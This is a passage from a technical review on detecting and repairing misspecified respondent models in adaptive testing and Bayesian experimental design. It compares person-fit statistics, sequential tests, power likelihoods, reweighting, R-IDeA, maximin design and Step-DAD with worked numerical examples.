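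The bounds have to come from simulated test-takers who fit the model. In *CUSUM-based person-fit statistics for adaptive testing* (2001), van Krimpen-Stoop and Meijer report that the method detected misfit better than other statistics. It suits runs of surprising answers, such as those caused by leaked items or by fatigue near the end of the test. It would be much less likely to flag the guesser, whose lucky answers are scattered through the test.

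A verdict of fit or misfit may also not be enough to diagnose the cause, as *Robustness of person-fit decisions in computerized adaptive testing* (2005) notes. Chen and colleagues' model of leaked items limits false accusations by controlling the expected share of false discoveries among the people and items it flags, but it attributes every departure from the baseline model to cheating. If the test actually measures two abilities, the model could flag some honest people.

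### How often do real people misfit?

Meijer (2001) points out in *Outlier detection in high-stakes certification testing* that most research on person fit in adaptive tests uses simulated answers. He analysed 1,392 real candidates for a professional certificate and could distinguish different types of misfit. He set the bounds for flagging misfit using a sample of real candidates. With such bounds, the share of people flagged depends largely on where the researcher sets them, so it is not an estimate of how common misfit is.

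*Applying modern psychometric techniques to melodic discrimination testing* gave people an adaptive listening test and checked their answers for misfit to the model, using Snijders's corrected statistic at the 5% level. The statistic flagged nobody. This is weak evidence that everyone fitted the model, because a check with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would wrongly flag at least one person in a group of 60 well-fitting people more than 95% of the time. The result may instead reflect the statistic's limited ability to detect misfit in adaptive data.

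A fixed questionnaire gives a clearer result. In *Validation for use in Colombia of the EORTC QLQ–THY34 questionnaire*, 10 thyroid cancer patients (2.5%) had a misfit score above 3, which chance alone should produce in about one patient in 740. The researchers found no personal or clinical characteristic that explained the unusual answers.

Misfit can matter even when the scores look ordinary. *Detection of aberrant item score patterns in a computerized personality test* (2010) applied a CUSUM to the answers of 428 people who took an adaptive personality test for career advice. The CUSUM results, combined with interviews and other personality measures, showed that similar trait estimates could mean different things for different people.

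These figures may understate departures that many people share. Braeken and van Laar (2025), in *Reducing Calibration Bias for Person Fit Assessment by Mixture Model Expansion*, explain that developers usually calibrate the model on data that include the misfitting people. If most of the calibration sample guesses, the estimated item parameters partly reflect the guessing, so guessers look normal.

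### Posterior predictive checks

Person-fit statistics look for particular kinds of odd pattern. A posterior predictive check lets the tester choose any feature of the data, such as the number of contradictions or the success rate on hard items. The computer draws parameter values from the posterior, simulates a new set of answers for each draw, and counts how often the simulated feature is at least as extreme as the real one. For a feature *T*, *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) gives a general formula, of which a common version is

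$$p = P\big(T(y_{\text{simulated}}) \ge T(y_{\text{observed}}) \;\big|\; y_{\text{observed}}\big)$$

A value close to zero suggests that the model is wrong. For adaptive data, each simulation should rerun the whole session, including the choice of questions, because different answers would have led to different questions.

Whether the check detects a wrong model depends on which feature it compares. The guesser's total score would look normal, since simulated test-takers also solve about half of their items. Her score on hard reserve items is a better choice, but a few items are not enough. If she solves four of ten items that the model gives her a 21% chance of solving, *p* is about 0.15, which is too high to raise concern.

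The check can also be too lenient, because the posterior has already been fitted to the same answers it is checked against. Checking the posterior against separate data, such as answers held in reserve, avoids this. *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent* (2025) notes that a failed check may offer limited guidance on how to build a better model.

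### Questions chosen to test the model

If the tester has a specific rival model in mind, the computer can look for questions on which the two models disagree. Catanach and Das rate a question by its expected discriminatory information:

$$\text{EDI}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{p'(y \mid x)}\left[\log \frac{p'(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Here *p* is the working model's prediction and *p*′ is the rival's, each averaged over what that model leaves unknown. The result is the average evidence that one answer would provide against the working model if the rival were true. This measure compares only predicted answers, so the two models can have completely different parameters.

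The even-odds $10 gamble has an expected information gain of zero under the expected utility model. If the rival model describes the loss-averse person from the same example, the gamble's expected discriminatory information is 0.08 bits. Raising the stakes to $100 increases this to 0.52 bits, because she then accepts only 10% of the time while the expected utility model still predicts 50%. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against expected utility takes about eight answers at $100, compared with more than 50 at $10.

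However, these questions may reveal little about the parameters the tester wants to know. Catanach and Das illustrate the trade-off with a weight on a spring that might be attached to a second, hidden weight. Measuring only the visible weight's velocity gave the most information about its motion. Measuring a mixture of velocity and position gave less, but was better at detecting the hidden weight.

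They didn't know how stiff the hidden weight's spring would be, so they averaged over a range of values. A tester must likewise describe the rival model in advance, because questions designed to detect loss aversion may be useless for detecting fatigue.

### Testing a whole class of models

The tester also needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to reject the model. An ordinary significance test isn't valid if the tester repeats it after every answer and stops at the first significant result, because each look is another chance of a false alarm. Ma and colleagues use a test that avoids this. In the notation used here, it compares a rival's predictions with the best that any parameter value of the current model can do:

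$$E_n = \frac{\prod_{t=1}^{n} q_t(y_t \mid x_t)}{\max_{\theta} \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid \theta, x_t)}$$

The rival's prediction *q* can change as answers arrive, but the tester must fix it before seeing each one. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below 2.5%, the tester rejects the model if *E* ever reaches 1/0.025, or 40.

The film service shows how this works. Its model says that a customer accepts four in seven films of one genre and one in seven of the other. The rival says that he accepts half of all films. Suppose the service has asked about ten comedies and ten dramas, and he has said yes to five of each. Both versions of the service's model then fit equally well, and

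$$E_{20} = \frac{(1/2)^{20}}{\left(\frac47\cdot\frac37\cdot\frac17\cdot\frac67\right)^5} \approx 39$$

This is just short of the threshold. Four more answers in the same proportions would raise *E* to 82, and the service would reject its model. But the service usually stops once it is 95% sure of a genre, and by then it has often asked too few questions for *E* to reach 40.

The test is valid however the computer chooses its questions. If the model is correct and the true θ replaces the best-fitting one in the denominator, each new answer multiplies the ratio by *q*/*p*. For any question, the average of this factor is the sum of *p* × *q*/*p* over the possible answers, which is the sum of the *q*s, or 1. The ratio therefore behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 40 chance of ever reaching $40, whatever bets she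 picks. The best-fitting θ makes the denominator at least as large as the true θ does, so *E* is no more likely than this ratio to cross the threshold by mistake.

The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test finds an error. Finding one depends on asking questions that would reveal it, so Ma and colleagues trained a system to propose a change to the model together with an experiment that should show whether the change is needed. They tested it on simulated physical systems governed by equations, not on people.

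In 400 systems, the initial model lacked a mechanism that the method could express, such as an outside force or a delayed effect. The method identified the missing mechanism exactly in 89.5% of these systems, using up to 32 experiments on each. A version that used the same test but chose model changes and experiments separately did so in 79.5%. In another 200 systems, the method could not express the missing mechanism. It rejected the initial model in 92.5% of these, correctly reported that none of its available changes was adequate in 88%, and accepted a wrong model in 5.5%.

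In calibration, the test wrongly rejected adequate models 2.1% of the time, within the permitted 2.5%. When the model was missing something, the test rejected it in 93.9% of ordinary cases and 80.5% of cases where the error was hard to see. The median number of experiments before rejection was about 8 in the ordinary cases and about 16 in the harder ones.

People would probably be harder to test because eight yes-or-no questions give only eight answers, while eight experiments normally gave about 500 measurements with little noise. However, doubling the measurements per experiment from 64 to 128 raised the best methods' success rates by only about one percentage point, and varying the experiments mattered more than making each one more precise.

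Given enough varied questions, the test can also reject a model whose error is too small to matter. For example, on a long exam with some easy items, it could reject the one-parameter model for the test-taker who carelessly fails a tenth of the items she could solve, even though the adaptive estimate of her ability is only 0.22 logits too low.

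## Which repairs work, and what do they cost?

A tester who suspects that the respondent model is wrong can change the model, the rule for learning from answers, or the choice of questions. Most of these repairs require extra questions if the model was right.

### Adding what the model lacks

The most direct repair is a richer model. Suppose the data come from *y* = *x*², and the researcher replaces the line through the origin, *y* = *bx*, with *y* = *bx* + *cx*². An information-seeking procedure that observed only at *x* = 1 under the line now divides its observations about equally between *x* = 0.5 and *x* = 1, so it collects data where the line was wrong. With σ = 0.1 and 100 observations, the mean squared error over the range falls from 0.033 to 0.00013.

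If the true relationship is a straight line, the richer model needs four times as many observations to reach the same accuracy. Even if the relationship is curved, the richer model can do worse when the data are few and noisy. With σ = 1, it overtakes the straight-line model only after about 30 observations. Serrano-Pedraza and colleagues found the same trade-off in short vision tests, where fixing the slope usually worked better than estimating it. The psi-marginal method limits the disadvantage of estimating the lapse rate.

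Adding a parameter requires knowing what the model is missing. Using a Gaussian process requires assuming only that the curve is fairly smooth, and in Park and Collins's simulations it kept improving after a linear reward function had stopped improving. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* cites Feng (2015) and Forster and colleagues (2025) for the idea of adding expressive components such as Gaussian processes to a model.

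Flexible models are harder to interpret. When *y* = *x*², the richer model above gives *b* = 0, so *b* no longer describes how steeply *y* rises over the range. A Gaussian process produces a curve, so a researcher who wants one figure for loss aversion has to define it as some feature of that curve. A Gaussian process added to an existing formula may also absorb part of what the formula should explain.

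### Weakening or replacing the likelihood

When nobody knows what is missing, the tester can keep the model and rely on it less. Generalised Bayesian updating replaces the likelihood in Bayes's rule with a loss ℓ, a penalty for predicting the answer badly:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\theta) \propto p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\; e^{-\omega\,\ell(\theta, x, y)}$$

The learning rate ω sets how much each answer counts. If the loss ℓ is −log *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) and ω is 1, the update is Bayes's rule. With the same loss and ω below 1, the update raises each likelihood to the power ω, which statisticians call a power likelihood. In regression with normal noise, this affects the estimate in the same way as multiplying the assumed noise variance by 1/ω.

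A questioner who assumes that shoppers name their preferred product 90% of the time multiplies her odds by 9 after one answer. If the real figure is 60%, she should multiply them by only 1.5, which ω = 0.18 achieves. The table shows her average log penalty, in bits, after one question. The penalty would be 1 if she asked nothing.

| | Shoppers are right 60% of the time | Shoppers are right 90% of the time |
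|---|---|---|
| ω = 1 | 1.42 | 0.47 |
| ω = 0.18 | 0.97 | 0.80 |

The weaker update prevents the harm, but it wastes much of the answer's value if the model was right. She also needs to know the real figure to choose the best ω.

A power likelihood widens the posterior and moves its peak only by giving the prior more influence. The estimate for the test-taker who guesses is still 0.69 logits too high. After 100 items, ω = 0.2 raises the reported standard error from 0.20 to 0.45, so the same error is about 1.5 reported standard errors instead of 3.5. If the model was right, the exam would need 500 items to bring the reported standard error back to 0.20.

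A power likelihood does not help the able student recover from a careless mistake either. With ω = 0.2, the mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 3.4 instead of 450, but each correct answer also shifts them less, so she still needs about 13 correct answers to undo the mistake.

A different loss can discount surprising answers more than ordinary ones. One example is the β-divergence loss:

$$\ell = -\frac{p(y)^{\beta-1}}{\beta-1} + \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{y'} p(y')^{\beta}$$

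where *p*(*y*) is short for *p*(*y* | θ, *x*) and the sum runs over the possible answers. With β = 1.5, the student's mistake shifts the odds by a factor of 3.9, and about six correct answers undo it. That is as good as adding a 2% allowance for mistakes to the model, and the examiner doesn't have to specify a mistake rate. *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* lists this loss as an option but warns that β is hard to choose.

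The study's own experiments mostly used a loss called weighted score matching, which suits numerical answers. It gives an answer *y* the weight

$$r = \omega\left(1 + \frac{(y-\gamma)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where γ is the predicted answer and *c* sets how far an answer can stray before it loses influence. The weight enters the loss squared, so an answer 3*c* from the prediction counts for about a tenth as much as one that matches it. The loss uses the slope of the log-likelihood as the answer changes, so it can't handle yes-or-no answers directly.

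### Using the weaker update to choose questions

The study also carries the new updating rule into the choice of questions. Its measure, the Gibbs expected information gain, is

$$\text{GEIG}(x) = \sum_y w(y \mid x)\; D_{KL}\big(p_{\text{new}}(\theta)\,\|\,p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\big), \qquad w(y \mid x) \propto \sum_\theta p_{\text{old}}(\theta)\, e^{-\omega\,\ell(\theta,x,y)}$$

For numerical answers, an integral replaces the sum over *y*. The measure gives less weight to answers that are suspect under the loss, and it approaches zero as ω approaches zero.

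In the test closest to a preference survey, simulated people compared two baskets of three goods on a sliding scale from 0 to 1. Each answered ten questions. The researchers used a power likelihood with ω = 0.6 and measured the error in the predicted answers over 50 sessions per setting.

| Updating rule | Choice of questions | Model right | 40% of answers corrupted | Wrong noise level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
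| Standard | Standard information gain | 0.144 | 0.205 | 0.346 |
| Power likelihood | Gibbs information gain | 0.139 | 0.150 | 0.322 |
| Power likelihood | Standard information gain | 0.169 | 0.189 | 0.354 |
| Power likelihood | Random | 0.131 | 0.155 | 0.354 |

The standard errors range from about 0.01 to 0.03, so many of these differences could be due to chance. The clearest result is that the weaker update helped when answers were corrupted. Random questions did about as well as the new query rule, so this test gives little reason to prefer the more complicated rule.

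When the model was right, the new method reduced accuracy much more in a drug-concentration task with only five observations. Using weighted score matching with ω = 0.2, it increased the distance between the predicted and true distributions of observations from 0.11 to 0.35. When half the observations were corrupted, it reduced this distance from 0.52 to 0.37.

Robust weighting can also treat good answers as bad. In a regression task where the true values were far from the prior, an existing way of setting *c* tightened the weights too quickly. Its prediction error was seven times the standard method's, even though the respondent model was correct. The researchers' own schedule, which lowers *c* gradually, avoided this but has three settings to tune.

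All these tests involved corrupted answers or wrong assumptions about noise. The study did not test a response formula of the wrong shape, which is the problem with the guesser and with the line fitted to a curve.

### Reweighting the answers

Reweighting makes answers to overused questions count for less. It uses the probability that the computer would pick each question, which Bayes's rule leaves out. In the simplest version, each answer's weight is *g*(*x*)/*q*(*x*), the question's share of the target distribution divided by its share of the questions asked.

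Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived weights for a computer that draws questions from a pool without repeating any. If the pool has *N* questions and the session uses *M* of them, the weight of the *m*-th answer is

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\left(\frac{1}{(N-m+1)\,q_m} - 1\right)$$

where *q<sub>m</sub>* is the probability with which the computer picked that question from those remaining. Random selection gives every answer a weight of 1. With a pool of 1,000 and a session of 100, a first question that was ten times as likely as under random selection gets a weight of 0.19. One that was a tenth as likely gets 9.1.

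Reweighting can correct some of the harm from an omitted feature. In the example of the annotator who likes neat formatting, the reward model wrongly rewarded formality because the adaptive rule had raised the share of near-ties from 14% to 50%. Weighting near-ties by 0.28 and the other comparisons by 1.72 restores the original balance and removes this error. But unequal weights make estimates noisier, so 100 comparisons weighted this way are about as precise as 66 equally weighted ones.

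Farquhar and colleagues found that when they fitted a linear regression to curved data, reweighting brought the line close to the best one after a few observations. When they trained neural networks with about 80,000 parameters to recognize images, reweighting removed the bias in the estimated loss, but most of the networks performed slightly worse with reweighting than without.

Their explanation is that two biases had been cancelling each other out. A network that overfits has a lower loss on its training examples than on new ones, while active selection favours hard examples, which raises the training loss. Reweighting removes only the second bias, which exposes the first. *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not* tested this explanation on a kind of network that overfits little. Reweighting should therefore have improved its performance, but it did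 not.

Farquhar and colleagues do recommend the weights for evaluating a finished model, where overfitting is no longer a concern. This supports using reweighting to estimate a chatbot's failure rate from an adaptive search.

Reweighting fully corrects the estimate only if the computer could have picked any question. If it never asks 10% of the questions and the average loss on those is 0.5, the corrected estimate of the overall loss is 0.05 too low. Many adaptive rules always pick the top-scoring question, so every other question has zero probability. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the scores into probabilities or occasionally picking a question at random.

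### A 20% share of random questions

If the computer draws one question in five from the target distribution and picks the most informative question the rest of the time, each question's share of the target distribution is at most five times its share of the questions asked. The factor for unrepresentative questions in Tang and colleagues' upper bound on error is then at most 5. Without the draws from the target distribution, it could be infinite.

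Asking some questions at random makes a session only modestly longer if the model is right. In Chapman and colleagues' survey, 20 adaptive questions gave about as much information as 50 random ones, or 2.5 times as much per question. At that rate, choosing 20% of the questions at random loses 12% of the information, so a session needs about 23 questions instead of 20.

How much a repair helps depends on what the tester does with the answers. The table gives the mean squared error over the range from 0 to 1 for several repairs on the line through the origin, with 100 observations and σ = 0.1.

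| Method | Truth is *y* = *x*² | Truth is a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| All observations at *x* = 1 | 0.033 | 0.00003 |
| The same with a power likelihood | 0.033 | 0.00003 |
| 20% random, equal weights | 0.030 | 0.00004 |
| 20% random, reweighted | 0.014 | 0.0005 |
| All random | 0.013 | 0.0001 |
| Adaptive, with a *cx*² term | 0.00013 | 0.00013 |

With equal weights, the 20 random observations barely move the line, because the other 80 are all at *x* = 1, where they have the most influence on the slope. Reweighting brings the slope close to its best-fitting value of 0.75, but it does so by giving almost no weight to the 80 adaptive observations, since *x* = 1 is a negligible part of the target distribution. If the truth is a line, this makes the error about 15 times as large as with equal weights.

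In an extreme case, where there are five equally common types of question and the adaptive rule always chooses the same one, a reweighted session of 100 questions would be worth about 25 random ones. If 20% of questions are chosen at random, the figure is never below 20.

Adding random items also changes the guesser's exam little. If a fifth of her items come from the earlier mix of easy and hard target items, then with equal weights the error in her estimated ability rises from 0.69 to 0.74 logits, while the squared error in predicting her answers falls from 0.0091 to 0.0084. The random items are more useful for checking the model. Exposure control also makes an exam use more of its pool, but it isn't meant to match a target distribution.

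### The R-IDeA rule

Tang and colleagues' R-IDeA rule tries to choose questions that are representative, informative and de-amplifying. It scores each question by multiplying three factors:

$$\text{EIG}(x)\;\times\;\left(1-\lambda\,\frac{\text{MMD}(h \cup x,\; g)}{\text{MMD}(h,\; g)}\right)\;\times\;\frac{1}{1+e^{-(|\hat f(x)-\tilde f(x)|-\tau)/\kappa}}$$

The first factor is the usual expected information gain. The second uses MMD (maximum mean discrepancy) to measure how much the questions asked so far, *h*, differ from the target distribution *g*. A question scores higher if adding it would reduce this difference, and λ sets how strongly this affects the score.

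The third factor is meant to favour questions on which learning will reduce the model's error instead of amplifying it. The computer trains a second predictor, *f̃*, to fit the answers while staying at least τ away from the current predictions, *f̂*. *f̃* is a rough substitute for the unknown best-fitting model. The rule gives more weight to questions on which the two predictors differ by more than τ, and κ sets how sharp that preference is.

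Tang and colleagues argue that when the current estimate is far enough from the best fit, the best fit must lie between the estimate and the truth. Their proof is mistaken, because distance alone doesn't determine direction. For example, if the best fit predicts 0, the truth is 0.1 and the current estimate is 1, the estimate is far from the best fit, but the truth lies between them. The rule may still work, simply because it selects queries about cases where the current estimate is probably furthest off.

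In simulations with a wrong model, R-IDeA predicted new data better than both random selection and the standard rule on three tasks: fitting a line to a curve, locating sound sources and measuring drug concentrations. When the model was right, it lost little or nothing. But these results depend on the settings, and the researchers have no systematic way to choose λ and τ. With λ = 0.25, R-IDeA did worse than random selection on the drug task, and also on the line-fitting task when the true curve was more complicated.

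*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, which shares two authors with the R-IDeA paper, reports less favourable results for R-IDeA. With corrupted observations, R-IDeA did worse than the standard method on regression (0.72 compared with 0.55, where lower is better) and slightly better on locating objects in two dimensions (0.10 compared with 0.12). When the model was right, R-IDeA scored 0.094 on the location task, while the standard method scored almost zero. R-IDeA also needs a known target distribution.

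### Designing for the worst case

*Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* treats misspecification as a game between the experimenter and an imaginary opponent called nature. The experimenter chooses how to pick questions, and nature then chooses the true process that makes the answers least informative. That process must stay close to the experimenter's model in Kullback–Leibler divergence, because otherwise nature could make every answer pure noise.

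The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1 that expresses trust in the model. The experimenter should raise each likelihood to the power α, as with a power likelihood, and pick the question with the largest

$$I_\alpha(x) = \frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}\,\log \sum_y \Big(\sum_\theta p(\theta)\,p(y\mid\theta,x)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

As α approaches 1, this becomes the usual expected information gain. With smaller values, the rule avoids questions for which some answers give much more information than others.

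The simulations covered two problems, fitting a line and running an A/B test, which compares the success rates of two options. In both, the data varied more than the model allowed. The table gives the typical error of the estimates over 10,000 simulated experiments.

| α | Line, random design | Line, best design | A/B test, random design | A/B test, best design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
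| 0.237 | 0.522 | 0.253 | 0.090 | 0.073 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

For the line, a good design mattered far more than distrusting the model. In the A/B test, a moderate α reduced the error by about 30%. Standard intervals contained the true values much too rarely, and smaller values of α brought their coverage closer to the stated level or above it. The researchers acknowledge that guarding against the worst case can make designs overly conservative.

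A robust design can leave an option untested. In one result, the standard rule assigned 41 of 100 people to the first of the two options, but the robust rule assigned none when α was 0.147 or less. The robust rule's estimates were still more accurate on average, but the simulations drew the true success rates from the experimenter's own prior. If that prior were wrong, leaving out an option would be much riskier.

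The robust measure discounts all questions equally, so it doesn't identify the ones the model gets wrong. In the shopper example, it still ranks the question that the model rates as 90% accurate (really 60%) above the one that really is 70% accurate. The Gibbs information gain with a power likelihood gives the same ranking. With ω = 0.18, the 60% question provides 0.03 bits instead of doing harm, but the 70% question would have provided 0.12 bits under the ordinary update.

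These query rules also fail to remove the blind spots. If the model predicts the same answer probabilities for every θ, as it does for the even-odds $10 gamble, both measures are zero. R-IDeA's score is zero too, because expected information gain is a factor in it. In Ma and colleagues' two-question example, R-IDeA would keep asking question 1 forever for any λ below 1. Choosing a share of the questions at random would include the neglected question, and so would using a model rich enough to make its answer uncertain.

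### Revising the plan during the session

Most adaptive questioning systems plan only one question ahead. Some newer systems instead use a neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated answers to plan whole sessions. The network then picks each question almost instantly, but it may choose poor questions if real answers differ from the simulated ones.

Hedman, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *Step-DAD*, pause the session and retrain the network for the remaining questions, using the posterior from the answers so far. They tested this on simulated people choosing between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Over 20 questions, total expected information gain was 2.2 with random selection, 4.5 with the usual one-step rule, 4.8 with a fixed network and 6.7 with a network retrained after ten questions. Retraining worked best around or just after the middle of the session, when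 there were enough answers to learn from and enough questions left for it to help.

Retraining also helped when the prior was wrong. In a task of locating a hidden source, the fixed network's information gain fell almost to zero as the true locations moved away from the prior, while the retrained network still gained information. Hedman and colleagues say that their method doesn't directly address misspecification, and they did not test it with a wrong response formula. Retraining would probably not help the guesser, because it relies on the same formula and her exam already revises its plan after every answer.

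### The same errors under different repairs

The table compares the repairs on three errors that people commonly make. Most entries are inferred from how the repairs work, because few studies have compared them directly.

| Repair | Occasional lapses | An omitted feature | Changing preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richer model | Helps if it has a lapse term | Helps if it includes the feature | Helps if the trait can drift |
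| Power likelihood or maximin update | Wider intervals, similar estimate | Wider intervals, similar estimate | Wider intervals, similar estimate |
| Loss that discounts surprises | Helps | Little help if the feature shifts many answers slightly | May discount the new answers |
| Reweighting to the target | No help | Restores the target's balance | No help |
| Random share of questions | Easy questions can reveal them | Can reveal the error | Can reveal the change |
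| R-IDeA | Not tested | Helped with a missing curve in simulations | Not tested |
| Retraining the plan | No direct help | No direct help | No direct help |

A tester can handle changing preferences by gradually reducing the weight of old answers. For example, the computer could multiply the weight of every earlier answer by 0.9 each time a new one arrives. If someone's preferences change after a long series of answers, the answers from before the change have only 35% of the total weight ten questions later. The drawback is that, even if preferences are stable, estimates never become more precise than about 19 equally weighted answers would make them, whereas without the reduction they would keep getting more precise.

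Richer models have the most evidence from real people, including the refitted curves in *Psychophysics with children*. Real tests such as *ROAR-CAT* already include random questions, though these are there to calibrate new items. The papers on generalised Bayesian design, R-IDeA, maximin design and Step-DAD report only simulations, and Farquhar and colleagues used artificial data and image collections.

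Computing time is an obstacle to trying some of these methods on people. In the simulated preference task, generalised Bayesian design took an average of about 13 minutes to choose and process each of ten questions, and the standard method was only slightly faster. Step-DAD would be easier to use in a live session, since about a minute of retraining produced a substantial gain in the source-location task.
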